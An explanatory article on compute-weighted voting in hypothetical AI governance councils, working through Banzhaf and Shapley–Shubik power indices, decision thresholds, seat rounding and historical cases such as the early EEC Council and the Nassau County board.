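# Voting power in AI governance bodies that weight members by compute

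## What does it mean to weight votes by compute?

Under compute-weighted voting, each member of a body that governs artificial intelligence (AI) casts votes in proportion to the computing power, or "compute", that it holds. The members might be states, as in most international organisations, or the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Shareholders vote on the same principle, with one vote per share, while the UN General Assembly gives every state one vote whatever its size. No known AI governance body weights votes by compute, so studies of the idea have to rely on worked examples and on older organisations that weight votes by something else.

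A council with four members might give the United States 75% of the votes, China 15%, the European Union 5%, and the rest of the world, voting as one member, 5%. These figures roughly match where the world's AI chips were located in 2025. If proposals pass by simple majority (more than 50% of the votes), the United States alone decides every proposal. The other three members' votes never change the result, so China has no more influence than the EU despite having three times as many votes. Even if China doubled its share to 30% at the expense of the United States, the United States would still have 60% and decide every proposal.

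### The vocabulary of weighted voting

Voting theory has several terms for situations like this one. The examples below use the four-member council and a second invented body, the five-developer council, in which Google DeepMind has 30% of the votes, OpenAI 27%, Anthropic 17%, Meta 16% and xAI 10%. Both councils decide by simple majority unless the example gives another threshold.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
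|---|---|---|
| Weight | The number or percentage of votes a member casts | China's weight in the four-member council is 15% |
| Threshold | The total weight a proposal needs in order to pass (the "quota" in the technical literature) | Under simple majority, more than 50% |
| Winning coalition | A set of members whose combined votes are enough to pass a proposal | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 57% |
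| Swing | A case in which one member's change of vote changes the outcome | Google DeepMind and Anthropic have 47%, and xAI's 10% lifts them to 57% |
| Veto | The position of a member without which nothing can pass | The United States at a threshold of 80%, since the others total 25% |
| Dictator | A member whose vote alone settles every decision | The United States under simple majority |
| Powerless member | A member with votes but no swings (a "dummy" in the technical literature) | China under simple majority |

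A member with a veto can block any decision but may need other members' votes to pass one. At a threshold of 80%, the United States could not pass a decision alone, but the support of any one of the other three members would be enough.

A member with a small weight can still have power. xAI, with 10% of the developers' votes, can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, but China, with 15% of the states' votes, never can under simple majority because another member holds more than half. Power indices count these changes, called swings, and use the counts to give each member a score.

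### Why compute, and how to count it

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. The other main technical inputs to AI are data and algorithms, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is by far the easiest of the three to govern. People can easily copy and share datasets, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over and an inspector can count them and work out their capacity. Large-scale training is also detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.

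The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, need very large amounts of compute, so a body that included the main holders of compute would include most of those able to build such models.

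Sastry and colleagues describe regulatory mechanisms, such as an international chip registry, compulsory reports on large training runs, and joint control by several parties over risky runs. They argue that governments can measure and regulate compute. Weighting votes by compute also assumes that whoever has more compute should have more say, which does not follow from compute being measurable. Some of the risks they list are also reasons against basing votes on compute. Governance through compute could concentrate power among a few actors. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a member's share of compute may become a worse guide to what it can build, and some specialised models with dangerous capabilities need little compute.

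A council that weighted votes by compute would need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the rated capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips, describes the conversion. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

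This unit rates chips by their listed specifications, but Epoch AI cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the work it does. In November 2026 it introduced an alternative index for inference (running finished models) that also counts memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while compute by the usual measure grew 2.6-fold. Because chips differ in memory and communication as well as raw speed, switching measures could shift votes between council members even if their chips stayed the same.

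Counting chips instead of computing capacity would make a clearer difference. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips, according to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

### Votes, seats and conditions for a treaty

A member's compute share is its percentage of all members' compute. The most direct way to use this share is to weight votes by it, so a member with 15% of the compute gets 15% of the votes. Any change in a member's compute then changes its voting weight, but not necessarily its influence.

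A body could instead reserve seats for large holders and give every seat one vote. Suppose a council guaranteed a seat to each member with at least 10% of the compute. On the shares above, the United States, with 75%, and China, with 15%, would each get a seat and one vote. The EU, with 5%, would need another route to a seat, such as election. Under this rule, a member just below the cut-off has a strong reason to acquire, or report, slightly more compute, while a member well above it gains no extra votes by growing.

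Compute can also determine whether a treaty takes effect. The treaty might require the holders of a set share of the world's compute to join first, so that early joiners are not bound while the largest holders stay out. With the four members above, any requirement over 25% gives the United States a veto over the treaty's start. A requirement of 90% gives China one as well, because the other three members hold only 85%. Once the treaty was in force, compute would have no further role unless the text provided one, and the parties could make all decisions by one state, one vote.

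### Who has the compute

The distribution looks different depending on whether one asks who owns the chips, who uses them or which country hosts them.

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in China.

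Counting compute by location gives a similar share for the United States and a larger one for China. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 clusters in the United States provided about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, and clusters in China 15%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives around 75% for the United States in 2025 and less than 5% for the EU. The paper draws partly on Epoch AI's data, so its US figure is not fully independent confirmation of Epoch AI's estimate.

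These percentages rest on fairly thin evidence. The dataset behind the country shares, presented in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The paper considers the overall distribution broadly representative but says that country shares might change dramatically. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats China's recorded figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

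A newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records and production data to trace where chips went. Epoch AI reports that, by this estimate, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, so the EU and the rest of the world together would have more voting weight than China. The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to 何.

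All of these are shares of a total that is growing very fast. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 just over 60 of the largest data centres, some still under construction, amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the compute then deployed. This implies a world total of about 44 million. If that is even roughly right, more than half of the compute in place by mid-2026 arrived after the date of the ownership estimates.

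### Where the two councils' numbers come from

The four-member council uses the 2025 figures by location. The American 75% and the Chinese 15% come from the estimates above. The EU's "less than 5%" is rounded up to 5%, which slightly overstates its share, and the rest of the world gets the remaining 5%. Treating the rest of the world as one member is a simplification, since it covers well over a hundred states that would seldom agree. The October 2026 figures would lower the American weight to 72% and the Chinese weight to 10%. The United States would still be a dictator under simple majority, and would remain one until its share fell to half.

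The weights for the five-developer council are less certain. They reflect the compute each developer used at the end of 2025, whoever owned the chips, and are based on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI is the best documented of the five because it disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The same article estimates 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI and a million or more for Anthropic.

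The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are rough guesses. Both labs are part of companies that also use compute for other purposes, such as recommending content and, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. Neither company publishes the split, and Epoch AI assumes as a first pass that each lab gets about half. Values of 1.9 million for Google DeepMind, 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.1 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for xAI fit these statements, and rounding them gives the council's weights.

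Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives fuller estimates for the same date. The table compares them with the council's weights. "Meta" here means Meta Superintelligence Labs, and xAI appears in the newer data as SpaceXAI, after SpaceX absorbed it. The new shares sum to 99% because of rounding.

| Developer | Weight in the council | Newer median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range (million) | Share by the newer median |
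|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 16% | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| xAI | 10% | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

These percentages are shares of the five developers' combined compute use. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, so a real council with these members would leave most of it unrepresented.

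OpenAI overtakes Google DeepMind on the newer medians, but the same coalitions win under simple majority as before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can pass a proposal together, and either can pass one with any two of the other three members. The older, rounder weights therefore still serve as an example. However, the ranges are wide enough to change which coalitions win. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the other four at their medians, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would together have about 53% of the votes, enough to outvote the other three.

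## How much influence does a share of the votes give?

Real bodies have also had members who, like China in the four-member council, had votes but no influence. Two well-known examples are the early European Community and a county board in New York, where, by the usual account, some members' votes could never affect a decision.

### Luxembourg and Nassau County

When the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, according to CVCE's *Evolution of the vote by qualified majority within the Council*. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the states in favour had exactly 11 votes without it. This could never happen, because the other five states all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg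 therefore had no influence on whether a proposal passed, even though it had about 6% of the votes.

This example, which textbooks often repeat, is slightly overstated. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that the 12-vote rule applied on its own only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted decisions also needed the support of at least four states. In those decisions, France, Germany and Italy had the 12 votes but needed a fourth state, and Luxembourg could complete the majority. This gave Luxembourg one swing, about 2% of all the members' swings under this rule.

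When the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes in the Council fell from 5.9% to 3.4%. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) note in *A Priori Voting Power* that its power nevertheless rose, which they attribute mostly to blunders in setting the weights.

The second case is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, near New York City. The board had six members for five towns and cities because the largest town, Hempstead, had two supervisors. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf used the board to argue that weighted voting does not work. According to a textbook from Moravian University, each Hempstead supervisor had 31 votes, Oyster Bay had 28, North Hempstead had 21, and Long Beach and Glen Cove had 2 each, and passing a measure took 58 of the 115 votes.

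Any two of the three largest members could pass a proposal, since even the smallest such pair had 59 votes. One large member and all three smaller ones together had at most 56, which was not enough. North Hempstead, with 21 votes, therefore had no influence, and neither did Glen Cove, with 2.

The real board may have worked a little differently. Neaher (1984), in *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board*, recounts that the county charter barred any town from casting more than half the votes, and that New York's highest court put Hempstead's share at 49.6%. Hempstead's 62 votes are 49.6% of 125, not 115. If a majority meant 63 votes, the two Hempstead supervisors together were one vote short, and any other member could have supplied it, so no member was powerless.

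In 1967 the same court nevertheless adopted Banzhaf's standard for county boards, according to Spatt's 1993 opinion in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*. The court reasoned that a legislator with 60% of the votes has 100% of the voting power under simple majority, and that a plan is invalid if a legislator who represents 5% of the people can never cast a decisive vote. The four-member council would fail both tests. In 1989, however, the US Supreme Court called Banzhaf's method "unrealistic". There is a separate dispute over whether members vote as independently as the method assumes.

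### The Banzhaf index

Banzhaf measured a member's power by the number of voting combinations in which it could change the outcome. Lionel Penrose had proposed essentially the same measure in 1946, but researchers forgot it, and several others later reinvented it (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*).

In a council of *n* members, the other *n* − 1 can divide into supporters and opponents in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. A member has a swing whenever the supporters lose without it and win with it. The absolute Banzhaf index turns this count into a fraction:

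absolute Banzhaf index = the member's swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

A member's absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that its vote decides the outcome if every other member tosses a coin to vote yes or no, which makes all coalitions of the others equally likely. In the 1958 Council, the other five states could divide in 32 ways. France's vote was decisive in 10 of them, Belgium's in 6 and Luxembourg's in none, so their absolute indices were 5/16, 3/16 and 0.

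The normalised version gives each member's share of the total:

normalised Banzhaf index = the member's swings ÷ all members' swings

The six states had 42 swings between them, of which France had 23.8%, Belgium 14.3% and Luxembourg none. France had 23.5% of the votes and Belgium 11.8%, so most of the power Luxembourg would have had in proportion to its votes went to Belgium and the Netherlands.

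Penrose instead asked how often a member ends up on the winning side. A member with no power does so half the time, by luck. France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions of the Council, or about 66%. Doubling the excess over one half gives 5/16, the same result as the first approach.

The normalised index is easier to read, but it can mislead in comparisons between voting rules. If three members have one vote each, each has an absolute index of 1/2 under simple majority. Under unanimity each has 1/4, because a member can decide the outcome only when both others vote yes. The normalised index is 1/3 under both rules. Felsenthal and Machover therefore recommend the absolute index for comparing rules and the normalised one only for comparing members under the same rule.

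### The five-developer council

In the five-developer council, Google DeepMind has 30% of the votes, OpenAI 27%, Anthropic 17%, Meta 16% and xAI 10%. Under a simple majority rule, 16 of the 32 possible coalitions win. The table groups them by type. "Smaller developers" means Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A member is decisive if the coalition would lose without it.

| Winning coalition | Number of coalitions | Votes | Decisive members | Swings |
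|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 1 | 57% | Both | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and one smaller developer | 3 | 67–74% | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 6 |
| Google DeepMind and two smaller developers | 3 | 56–63% | All three | 9 |
| OpenAI and two smaller developers | 3 | 53–60% | All three | 9 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and two smaller developers | 3 | 83–90% | None | 0 |
| Google DeepMind and all three smaller developers | 1 | 73% | Google DeepMind | 1 |
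| OpenAI and all three smaller developers | 1 | 70% | OpenAI | 1 |
| All five | 1 | 100% | None | 0 |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have 8 swings each, and the three smaller developers have 4 each, for a total of 28. The normalised Banzhaf index is therefore 28.6% for each of the two largest and 14.3% for each of the others.

xAI's 10% gives it as much power as Anthropic's 17% because the extra votes never make a difference. A smaller developer is decisive when it joins one of the two largest and one other smaller developer. Google DeepMind and Meta have 46%, for example, so they need at least a little over 4% more. Anthropic and xAI can both supply that. Nor can Anthropic do anything alone with Google DeepMind that xAI cannot, since both pairs fall short of a majority. The council would make exactly the same decisions if the two largest had two votes each, the other three had one each, and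 a proposal needed four of the seven.

In *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, Kurz (2018) describes a company whose four shareholders own 42%, 40%, 9% and 9%. The largest shareholder can pass a proposal with any one of the others, and the other three can pass one without the largest only if they all agree. The owner of 40% therefore has the same power as each owner of 9%, which is 1/6, and the largest shareholder has 1/2.

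A body with five members has few enough possible coalitions to check by hand. The EU, with 25 members in 2004, had more than 33.5 million, according to Słomczyński and Życzkowski's *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*. Working out members' power in a body of that size requires a computer.

### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. If the members join a coalition one at a time, a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member's votes take the total past the threshold.

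With *n* members there are *n*! orders, where *n*! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If a member has a swing when it joins a coalition of *s* others, those others can arrive in *s*! orders, and the members still to come can follow in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. Adding up over all of the member's swings gives the index:

Shapley–Shubik index = the sum of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)!] ÷ *n*!

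The council's five developers can join in 120 different orders. Google DeepMind has one swing when it joins OpenAI alone, which accounts for 6 orders. It has six swings when it joins two members, each accounting for 4 orders, and one when it joins the three smaller developers, which accounts for another 6. The total is 36 orders, or 30%. Anthropic has four swings, all when it joins two members, for a total of 16 orders, or 13.3%. Meta and xAI each have the same total as Anthropic.

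| Developer | Share of votes | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 1/2 | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 1/2 | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 1/4 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Meta | 16% | 1/4 | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| xAI | 10% | 1/4 | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Both indices count the same swings but weight them differently. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index treats every size of coalition as equally likely, and coalitions of the same size as equally likely. With four other members, there are six coalitions of two but only four of one and four of three, so each coalition of two gets less weight. All of the smaller developers' swings involve coalitions of two, so they score slightly lower on the Shapley–Shubik index.

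### Influence or a share of a prize

The two indices often give similar results, but they differ sharply when one member has a large share of the votes and many others have small shares. Suppose one member of a council has 40% of the votes, sixty others have 1% each, and decisions need a simple majority. The large member has about 66% of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index and more than 99.9% by the normalised Banzhaf index.

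The two indices differ because they make different assumptions about how the sixty small members vote. If each small member votes by tossing a coin, about 30 will vote yes, and it is extremely unlikely that fewer than 11 or more than 50 will. The large member decides the outcome whenever the number of yes votes among the sixty is from 11 to 50. The Shapley–Shubik index treats 5 or 55 yes votes as just as likely as 30, so the small members decide the outcome without the large one much more often.

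The right figure depends on what "power" means. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power, a member's influence over whether a proposal passes, from P-power, a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. The Banzhaf index measures I-power, while the Shapley–Shubik index, which comes from the theory of bargaining games, measures P-power.

In most decisions of an AI body, voting power would mean influence over the outcome rather than a share of a prize. A limit on large training runs, for example, would affect every member however it voted, and the winning side would have nothing to divide. The sociologist James Coleman raised this objection to the Shapley–Shubik index in 1971, arguing that collective bodies usually decide whether to take some action, not how to divide a prize. The prize model fits better if the members vote on how to divide something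 fixed, such as a budget or a pool of chips, and the winning side keeps it all. The model also requires members to make binding deals before the vote, so it does not suit secret ballots, where no one can check whether the others kept their word.

In 1995 Felsenthal and Machover considered the Shapley–Shubik index the only reasonable one, but they reversed their position three years later and now doubt that the idea of P-power is coherent. The Shapley–Shubik index can also be read as a measure of influence. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that it follows from assuming that voters share a common tendency to support or oppose a proposal. Felsenthal and Machover reply that this treats voters as clones, which is a claim about how they behave and goes beyond the voting rule.

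Some empirical evidence supports using the Banzhaf index where holdings are concentrated. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by Dennis Leech of large companies with a few big shareholders and very many small ones. The Banzhaf index matched expert judgement of the big shareholders' real power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did. Companies differ from treaties, but the ownership of these companies resembles the distribution of compute, so the Banzhaf index seems the better choice for measuring members' power to pass or block AI rules.

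### When votes and influence converge

In some bodies, a share of the votes is a good guide to power. Penrose argued in 1952 that this happens under simple majority when there are many members and none is large. In the formal version, as *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) states it, the ratio of any two members' power approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of members grows:

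power of *i* ÷ power of *j* → weight of *i* ÷ weight of *j*

This became known as Penrose's limit theorem, although his proof was faulty. Felsenthal and Machover explain that the conditions he gave are not enough to guarantee the result. It does hold in many cases, however. Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved one version in 2004 for the Banzhaf index when the threshold is half the votes. Roughly, it requires that members' weights come from a fixed list of whole numbers, and that each group of members with the same weight keeps a lasting share of the total weight as new members join.

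The Shapley–Shubik index comes close to the weights under weaker conditions. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating power by weights*, cites a 1982 result by Abraham Neyman that this happens whenever the largest weight is small enough and the threshold is not too near 0 or 100%.

Kurz proves with a family of examples that no such general result is possible for the Banzhaf index. In one of them, a single member has 242 votes (8.3% of the total), 2,662 others have one vote each, and half the votes are enough to pass a proposal. If the others vote by coin toss, their votes rarely stray more than about a hundred from an even split, so the large member's 242 votes almost always decide the outcome. That member has more than 99% of the power by the Banzhaf index but about 9% by the Shapley–Shubik index. Keeping the largest share small therefore does not guarantee that influence matches votes, because it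 also matters how much larger that share is than the others.

Concentrated compute violates the conditions more clearly. The example council of states has four members, the largest with a 75% share, and the council of developers has five, the largest with 30%. Political scientists count the "effective number" of parties in a parliament by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. This measure of concentration gives 4.4 for the developers and only 1.7 for the states. If the rest of the world were split into a hundred members, the figure for the states would still be 1.7, because the American share makes up most of the sum, and the United States would still decide everything.

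Adding up the gaps between each member's share of the votes and its share of the power shows how far the two councils are from the limit. Kurz does this in his other paper for a company with three large shareholders, at 35%, 34% and 17%, and many small ones with the remaining 14%. Any two of the large shareholders have a majority, so each has a third of the power and the small ones have none. The gaps total about 33 percentage points. By the same method, with the normalised Banzhaf index, the total is about 12 points for the five developers and 50 for the four states. The developers' votes are a fair guide to their power, but that depends on their particular shares and on the threshold, and no theorem guarantees it for such a small body.

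### When shares buy whole seats

A council can weight votes by compute share as precisely as it likes. If it converts shares into seats instead, it has to round to whole numbers, and rounding can change who has influence.

One way to allocate seats is to give the smallest member one seat, divide every other member's share by the smallest share, and round to the nearest whole number. Rockland County, New York, used this method, with population instead of compute, to divide 18 legislative seats among five towns. The courts accepted the resulting 12% variation in the number of people per legislator, according to Spatt. The method gives the five developers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 seats, or 11 in total. If each developer's delegates vote together and six seats are needed to win, the same coalitions win as before, so each developer keeps the same power.

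A council with ten seats has to drop one of the 11. The developers' shares entitle them to 3, 2.7, 1.7, 1.6 and 1 seats. A common method first gives each member the whole number of seats in its share, which uses eight, and then gives the last two to the members with the largest fractions left over, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, entitled to 1.6 seats, gets one.

| Developer | Compute share | Seats out of 11 | Banzhaf index | Seats out of 10 | Banzhaf index |
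|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 30% | 3 | 28.6% | 3 | 30.8% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 3 | 28.6% | 3 | 30.8% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 2 | 14.3% | 2 | 23.1% |
| Meta | 16% | 2 | 14.3% | 1 | 7.7% |
| xAI | 10% | 1 | 14.3% | 1 | 7.7% |

With ten seats, Anthropic has three times as much power as Meta, although its compute share is only one percentage point higher. The published estimates are too uncertain to reliably show which company has more compute, so a seat and a lot of influence would depend on measurement error.

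Rounding can also leave small members with no seats. Under the same method, a five-seat council of the four states would give four seats to the United States, one to China and none to the EU or the rest of the world. Guaranteeing each member at least one seat would prevent this but would give small members more than their share.

When members hold seats, their influence also depends on whether each member's delegates must vote together. Suppose the four states have 20 seats, which divide exactly into 15, 3, 1 and 1. If the 15 American delegates follow instructions from Washington, the United States decides every vote. If all 20 delegates vote independently, each has a 17.6% chance of casting the deciding vote, including the single delegate from the EU.

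At the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, long before anyone had a formula for voting power, Luther Martin of Maryland feared that each state's members of the House of Representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would dominate. In practice, party, region and economic interest divided the House more than state loyalty did. Felsenthal and Machover add that even with bloc voting, the 13 states' power would have been almost exactly proportional to their seats, since the largest had only 10 of 65. In a body that weights members by compute, delegates who represent the same government or company would be much more likely to vote together than elected politicians, and the shares are much less even.

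In the US Electoral College, most states cast all their votes for one presidential candidate. *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College* (Miller, 2009) finds that this gives voters in the largest states a substantial advantage, partly offset by the allotment of electoral votes, which favours small states. Voting power therefore depends on both the number of seats and the way delegates cast their votes.

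Nassau County shows how much a calculation of power can depend on whether members vote together. A county law, adopted in 1972 and effective from 1976, measured each supervisor's power by the chance of casting a decisive vote, and counted Hempstead's power as the sum of its two supervisors' power. This came to about 55%, close to the town's 56% of the population. But Banzhaf scores cannot simply be added, because they assume that members vote independently. Under the 1972 plan, the two supervisors had 70 votes in total and a proposal needed 71, so together they could pass anything with the support of one other member. If they always voted together, Hempstead's normalised Banzhaf index would be 79%.

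## How does the decision threshold change who has influence?

In the four-member council, a threshold above 75% would force the United States to find partners, which would give the other three members influence. Their influence doesn't grow steadily as the threshold rises, however, and one increase removes all the influence that the EU and the rest of the world had gained.

The table gives each member's normalised Banzhaf index at every threshold above one half.

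| Threshold | Smallest winning coalitions | United States | China | EU | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50%, up to 75% | United States alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 75%, up to 80% | United States and any other member | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | United States and China; or United States, EU and rest of the world | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | United States and China | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
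| Above 90%, up to 95% | United States, China and either small member | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Above 95% | All four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the threshold is above 75% but no higher than 80%, the United States needs only one partner and any member will do, so China's 15% gives it no more influence than the EU's 5%. The United States has seven swings, and each of the three smaller members has one.

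If the threshold is above 80%, the United States can no longer win with only the EU or only the rest of the world. It needs either China or both of those small members, whose votes bring its total to exactly 85%. China now has three swings, and the EU still has one.

Above a threshold of 85%, the other three members can't pass a decision without China either. Every winning coalition then includes the United States and China, which together hold 90% of the votes and can pass a decision on their own, so the EU and the rest of the world are powerless again. They regain some influence above 90%, when the two largest members need a third. Above 95%, every decision requires all four members.

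As the threshold changes, China's share of influence rises from nothing to 50% and then falls to 25%. The EU could ask for a stricter threshold as a safeguard, but it would lose all its influence if the threshold rose from 85% to 86%.

The EU also gains less from unanimity than its 25% share of swings suggests. Its absolute Banzhaf index is 1/8 both at an 80% threshold and under unanimity. Its share grows only because the United States goes from seven swings to one.

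### Blocking, initiating and acting

A swing lets a member do two things: defeat a proposal that would otherwise pass, or rescue one that would otherwise fail. The Banzhaf index does not distinguish between them. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, measured them separately and added a third measure for the body as a whole. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, gives the formulas, where *n* is the number of members:

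ability to act = winning coalitions ÷ 2ⁿ

power to block = the member's swings ÷ winning coalitions

power to initiate = the member's swings ÷ losing coalitions

The ability to act is the probability that a proposal passes if every member votes by coin toss. The power to block is the proportion of passing proposals that a member could defeat by switching to no, and the power to initiate is the proportion of failing proposals that the member could pass by switching to yes. In both example councils, half of all coalitions win under simple majority, so each member's power to block equals its power to initiate. The two diverge at higher thresholds.

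| Threshold in the four-member council | Winning coalitions (of 16) | Ability to act | US power to initiate | China's power to block | China's power to initiate | EU's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50%, up to 75% | 8 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 75%, up to 80% | 7 | 44% | 78% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Above 80%, up to 85% | 5 | 31% | 45% | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | 4 | 25% | 33% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
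| Above 90%, up to 95% | 3 | 19% | 23% | 100% | 23% | 33% |
| Above 95% | 1 | 6% | 7% | 100% | 7% | 100% |

The United States has a veto at all of these thresholds, so raising the threshold gives it no extra protection and makes it harder to get anything passed. China gains a complete veto above 85%, but any further increase only reduces its ability to initiate action.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar argument in 1943, during the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States, which then had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the vote, which would give it a veto. Keynes replied that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it would increase American power to block them. According to Leech, the Americans insisted because they did not trust the new institutions. The IMF's most important decisions now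 require 85% of the vote.

The pattern also appears in larger bodies. Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, modelled an EU Council of 27 states and adjusted the weights at each threshold to keep each state's Banzhaf share constant. As the threshold rose, Germany's share stayed at 9.5%, but its power to block climbed towards 100% and its power to initiate fell to a low level.

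A member can hold a veto even when its Banzhaf share is proportionate to its population. Ontario County, New York, has 21 supervisors and sets their votes so that each one's Banzhaf share matches the population represented. In *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) found that for decisions needing three-quarters of the votes, the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, had to receive 26.5% of the votes. That gave Victor a veto, because no such decision can pass if a member with more than 25% of the votes opposes it.

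They trace the problem to the assumption that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no. Under that assumption, the yes votes seldom come near three-quarters, so the index depends on rare cases. They instead assume that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the threshold. In the four-member council at 85%, this gives the United States 68% of the power, China 17% and the other two about 8% each, which is much closer to the members' shares of the votes than the standard index's 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The drawback is that two thresholds can produce different scores even if the same coalitions win, as at 81% and 85%.

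### What a stricter threshold costs

In the five-developer council, raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds cuts the number of winning coalitions from 16 to 9, out of 32 possible coalitions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which together hold 57% of the votes, can no longer pass a decision by themselves, and neither can win with only two of the smaller developers.

Raising the decision threshold hardly changes the members' shares of power. The two largest members go from 28.6% each to 30.4%, and the other three from 14.3% each to 13.0%. The higher threshold has a much larger effect on members' power to block or initiate decisions. Google DeepMind's power to block rises from 50% to 78%, while its power to initiate falls from 50% to 30%. xAI's power to block rises from 25% to 33%, and its power to initiate falls from 25% to 13%.

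The threshold matters most when the council has to act quickly. Suppose it needs to halt a dangerous training run at Google DeepMind within days, and Google DeepMind objects. Under a simple majority rule, OpenAI and any two of the smaller developers can order the halt. Under a two-thirds rule, all four other developers must agree, so any one of them can block the halt or demand something in return for its vote.

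Coleman found that the UN Security Council's rules had left it almost unable to act from the start. A decision needed all five permanent members and at least two of the other six, so only 57 of 2,048 possible coalitions (2.8%) could win. After the Council grew to 15 members, with nine votes required, 2.6% of coalitions could win. Leech likewise concluded, in a study of the EU's Nice Treaty, that the threshold was too high for the Council of Ministers to decide effectively.

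These percentages help compare rules, but they do not predict how many proposals will pass. Governments negotiate before they vote and tend not to propose measures that are sure to fail. A council with a 28% ability to act might pass nearly everything that reaches a vote, but its members would have to make more concessions first, which takes time.

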